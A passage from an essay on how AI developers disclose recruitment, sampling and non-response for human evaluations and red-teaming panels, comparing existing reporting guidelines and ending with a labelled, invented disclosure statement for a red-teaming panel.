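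Delphi studies have similar gaps. In *Existing guidance on reporting of consensus methodology* (2022), Van Zuuren, Logullo and colleagues looked for audits of how researchers report consensus methods. According to a summary by Gattrell and colleagues, they found 18, of which 14 covered only Delphi studies. Common omissions included how organisers had selected panelists, what the panelists' backgrounds were and how many responded in each round. The summary gives no overall rate for these omissions.

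It is too early to tell whether ACCORD has helped. *Improving the Transparency and Replicability of Consensus Methods* reports that one journal's editor has strongly encouraged authors to use it since July 2024. Evidence from CONSORT suggests that encouragement alone may achieve little.

### Guidelines written for AI research

AI researchers already have guidelines of their own. In *Human Participants in AI Research*, McKee (2023) used a language model to annotate every paper from two major conferences, NeurIPS (2021 and 2022) and AAAI (2021 to 2023). About 9% of the papers involved collecting new data from people.

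| Of the papers with human participants | NeurIPS | AAAI | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported an independent ethics review | 53.6% | 9.9% | 25.8% |
| Reported participants' consent | 43.8% | 2.6% | 17.5% |
| Reported payment | 33.6% | 19.5% | 24.6% |

These figures are now mainly of historical interest, and McKee calls the analysis exploratory. Like the later audits, the figures measure what authors reported rather than what they did. The large gap between the conferences could reflect different submission rules or different kinds of study.

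McKee, who works at Google DeepMind, recommends that authors report where and how they recruited participants, how they sampled them, how long the study took and what they paid. Authors may put these details in an appendix. The list doesn't include how many people declined, so a paper could follow it fully and still leave readers unable to assess non-response bias.

The Human Evaluation Datasheet, which Anastasia Shimorina and Anya Belz developed for language processing, is more detailed about raters. Researchers record how many raters they used, how they recruited them, and whether the raters were experts, were paid or already knew the researchers. They also record how they chose the outputs to be rated. Completed datasheets would have supplied much of the information that Mei and colleagues could not find in published papers.

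*REFORMS* has items on the population a claim is about, the sampling frame, and whether the evaluation data are representative. It is mainly for scientists who use machine learning to study other subjects, such as disease or voting, but the same items apply to benchmarks.

*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) reviews 68 papers on the reporting of AI evaluations and introduces a short summary sheet for general-purpose models. (Evaluation Cards, the public monitor of benchmark results, is a separate project.) On the sheet, developers list the languages and types of input they tested, each benchmark with its score, metric and prompting method, and any outside organisation that assessed the model's risks. The sheet has no field for how they recruited raters or chose test questions, although they could add this in the footnotes.

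| Guideline | Recruitment source | Sampling method |
|---|---|---|
| McKee | Yes | Yes |
| Human Evaluation Datasheet | Yes, for raters | Yes, for the outputs they rate |
| *REFORMS* | Yes, as the sampling frame | Partly, through representativeness |
| Dhar and colleagues | No separate field | No separate field |

EvalCards omit this information because Dhar and colleagues want a sheet that is easy to write and read, and because many of the scores on it come from automated tests with no human raters. When a score does depend on people, though, two more lines would be a small addition.

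### What the law requires

Dhar and colleagues expect reporting requirements to develop alongside regulation, and cite Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act. The article requires providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks to evaluate those models and to conduct and document adversarial testing, which includes red-teaming. Providers can meet this duty without publishing who tested the model, how they recruited the testers, how many people declined or how they sampled the tasks.

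AAPOR's professional code requires public disclosure of recruitment and sampling, but it is not a law. AAPOR expects everyone who conducts surveys to follow the code, yet only AAPOR members pledge to do so. An AI company that is not a member can publish a staff survey without answering to AAPOR.

A medical journal's editor can refuse a paper that omits required details, but a company that publishes a model report on its own website has no editor. Unless a regulator, a large customer or the company's own policy enforces an AI reporting standard, it is likely to make as little difference as unenforced guidelines did in medicine.

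### Cost and speed

How much work disclosure takes depends mostly on when the developer starts keeping records. A team can easily count invitations as they go out, but reconstructing the number months later may mean searching old emails or asking a contractor that never kept it. Developers may object that a long checklist would delay a release or use up time better spent on testing, but those burdens are smaller if they keep records from the start.

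Checking also takes time. The expert in Blanco and colleagues' experiment spent an average of 87 minutes on each manuscript. At that rate, checking 20 separate tests in a model report would take about 29 hours, or most of one person's working week. That much time matters to a small academic team but is minor for a company that spends months on a model.

A standard can also allow for deadlines. AAPOR requires researchers to disclose the most important details at release but gives them 30 days from a request to supply others, such as the counts needed to calculate a response rate. AAPOR's *Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026) explains that if a contractor withholds some information about the sample, researchers can say so. An AI developer could publish its selection criteria, invitations and exclusions with the result and provide the rest later.

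### Privacy, dangerous tests and trade secrets

Privacy is a stronger objection to disclosure for small groups of specialists. AAPOR forbids disclosures that could identify participants when combined with other available information, and tells researchers to consider what current AI tools could infer. Developers can usually meet the same standard by publishing totals and broad categories instead of individual profiles.

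Secrecy is justified when publishing a test would help someone cause harm. AAPOR's requirement to disclose the exact wording of every question would be reckless for a test about biological weapons. But a developer can withhold the questions and still publish how the people who answered them were selected.

Commercial confidentiality can protect a company's suppliers, prices and unreleased products. AAPOR recognises a similar interest by requiring its members to keep clients' information confidential unless the client agrees to release it. Members must also tell clients in advance what must be disclosed if the research is released publicly. A client can therefore keep a whole study private, but it can't expect to publish a favourable result and keep the basic methods secret. The same rule would be reasonable for AI companies.

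A rule about what published results must contain could discourage publication, because a company can comply by publishing nothing, while publishing an imperfect report exposes it to criticism. This is a serious drawback for safety tests, and a reporting standard alone can't fix it. Regulators or customers would also have to insist that companies report certain tests.

McKee warns that testers who sign a company's confidentiality agreement may be afraid to report risks, even if the agreement allows it, because the legal language is hard to understand. This gives developers another reason to disclose the terms in plain language.

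### Disclosure to an outside reviewer

When details can't be made public, a developer can show them to an outside reviewer, which STREAM already allows. Similarly, if AAPOR formally investigates a complaint, the researchers must provide enough additional detail for another researcher to evaluate the study professionally. METR's review of Anthropic's survey shows that outside review can work for AI.

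The reviewer must be able to see the original records, such as the invitation list and the excluded answers, because a summary can repeat the mistake under review. The developer should not have the power to block the review, as Anthropic had with METR's, because otherwise readers of a favourable review can't know whether an earlier, unfavourable one was suppressed. It would also help if someone other than the developer chose the reviewer.

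Private review, even by a good reviewer, only partly replaces publication, because readers have to trust one person's judgment and can't reanalyse the data with different assumptions. It is therefore best for truly sensitive details, alongside a short public statement of the basic numbers.

### A disclosure statement for an invented panel

The following statement is invented. It describes a red-teaming panel in about 100 words.

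> *This example is invented.* The target population was microbiologists with doctorates who question the model in English. From a contractor's list of 900 scientists, the company invited all 240 microbiologists with doctorates who did not work for an AI developer. Sixty accepted, but ten withdrew before starting. The other 50 each received $1,000 and together made 1,000 attempts to obtain dangerous laboratory instructions. The company excluded 40 attempts, two of them successful, because two testers had shared an account. Twelve of the remaining 960 attempts succeeded. The company ran no other panel on this model. Testers may discuss the exercise but not their prompts.

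A reader can calculate from these numbers that 21% of the people invited took part and that 1.25% of the counted attempts succeeded. Restoring the excluded attempts would raise the success rate to 1.4%, so the exclusions made little difference. The reader also knows that 180 microbiologists declined and that the panel did not test what people could obtain in other languages.
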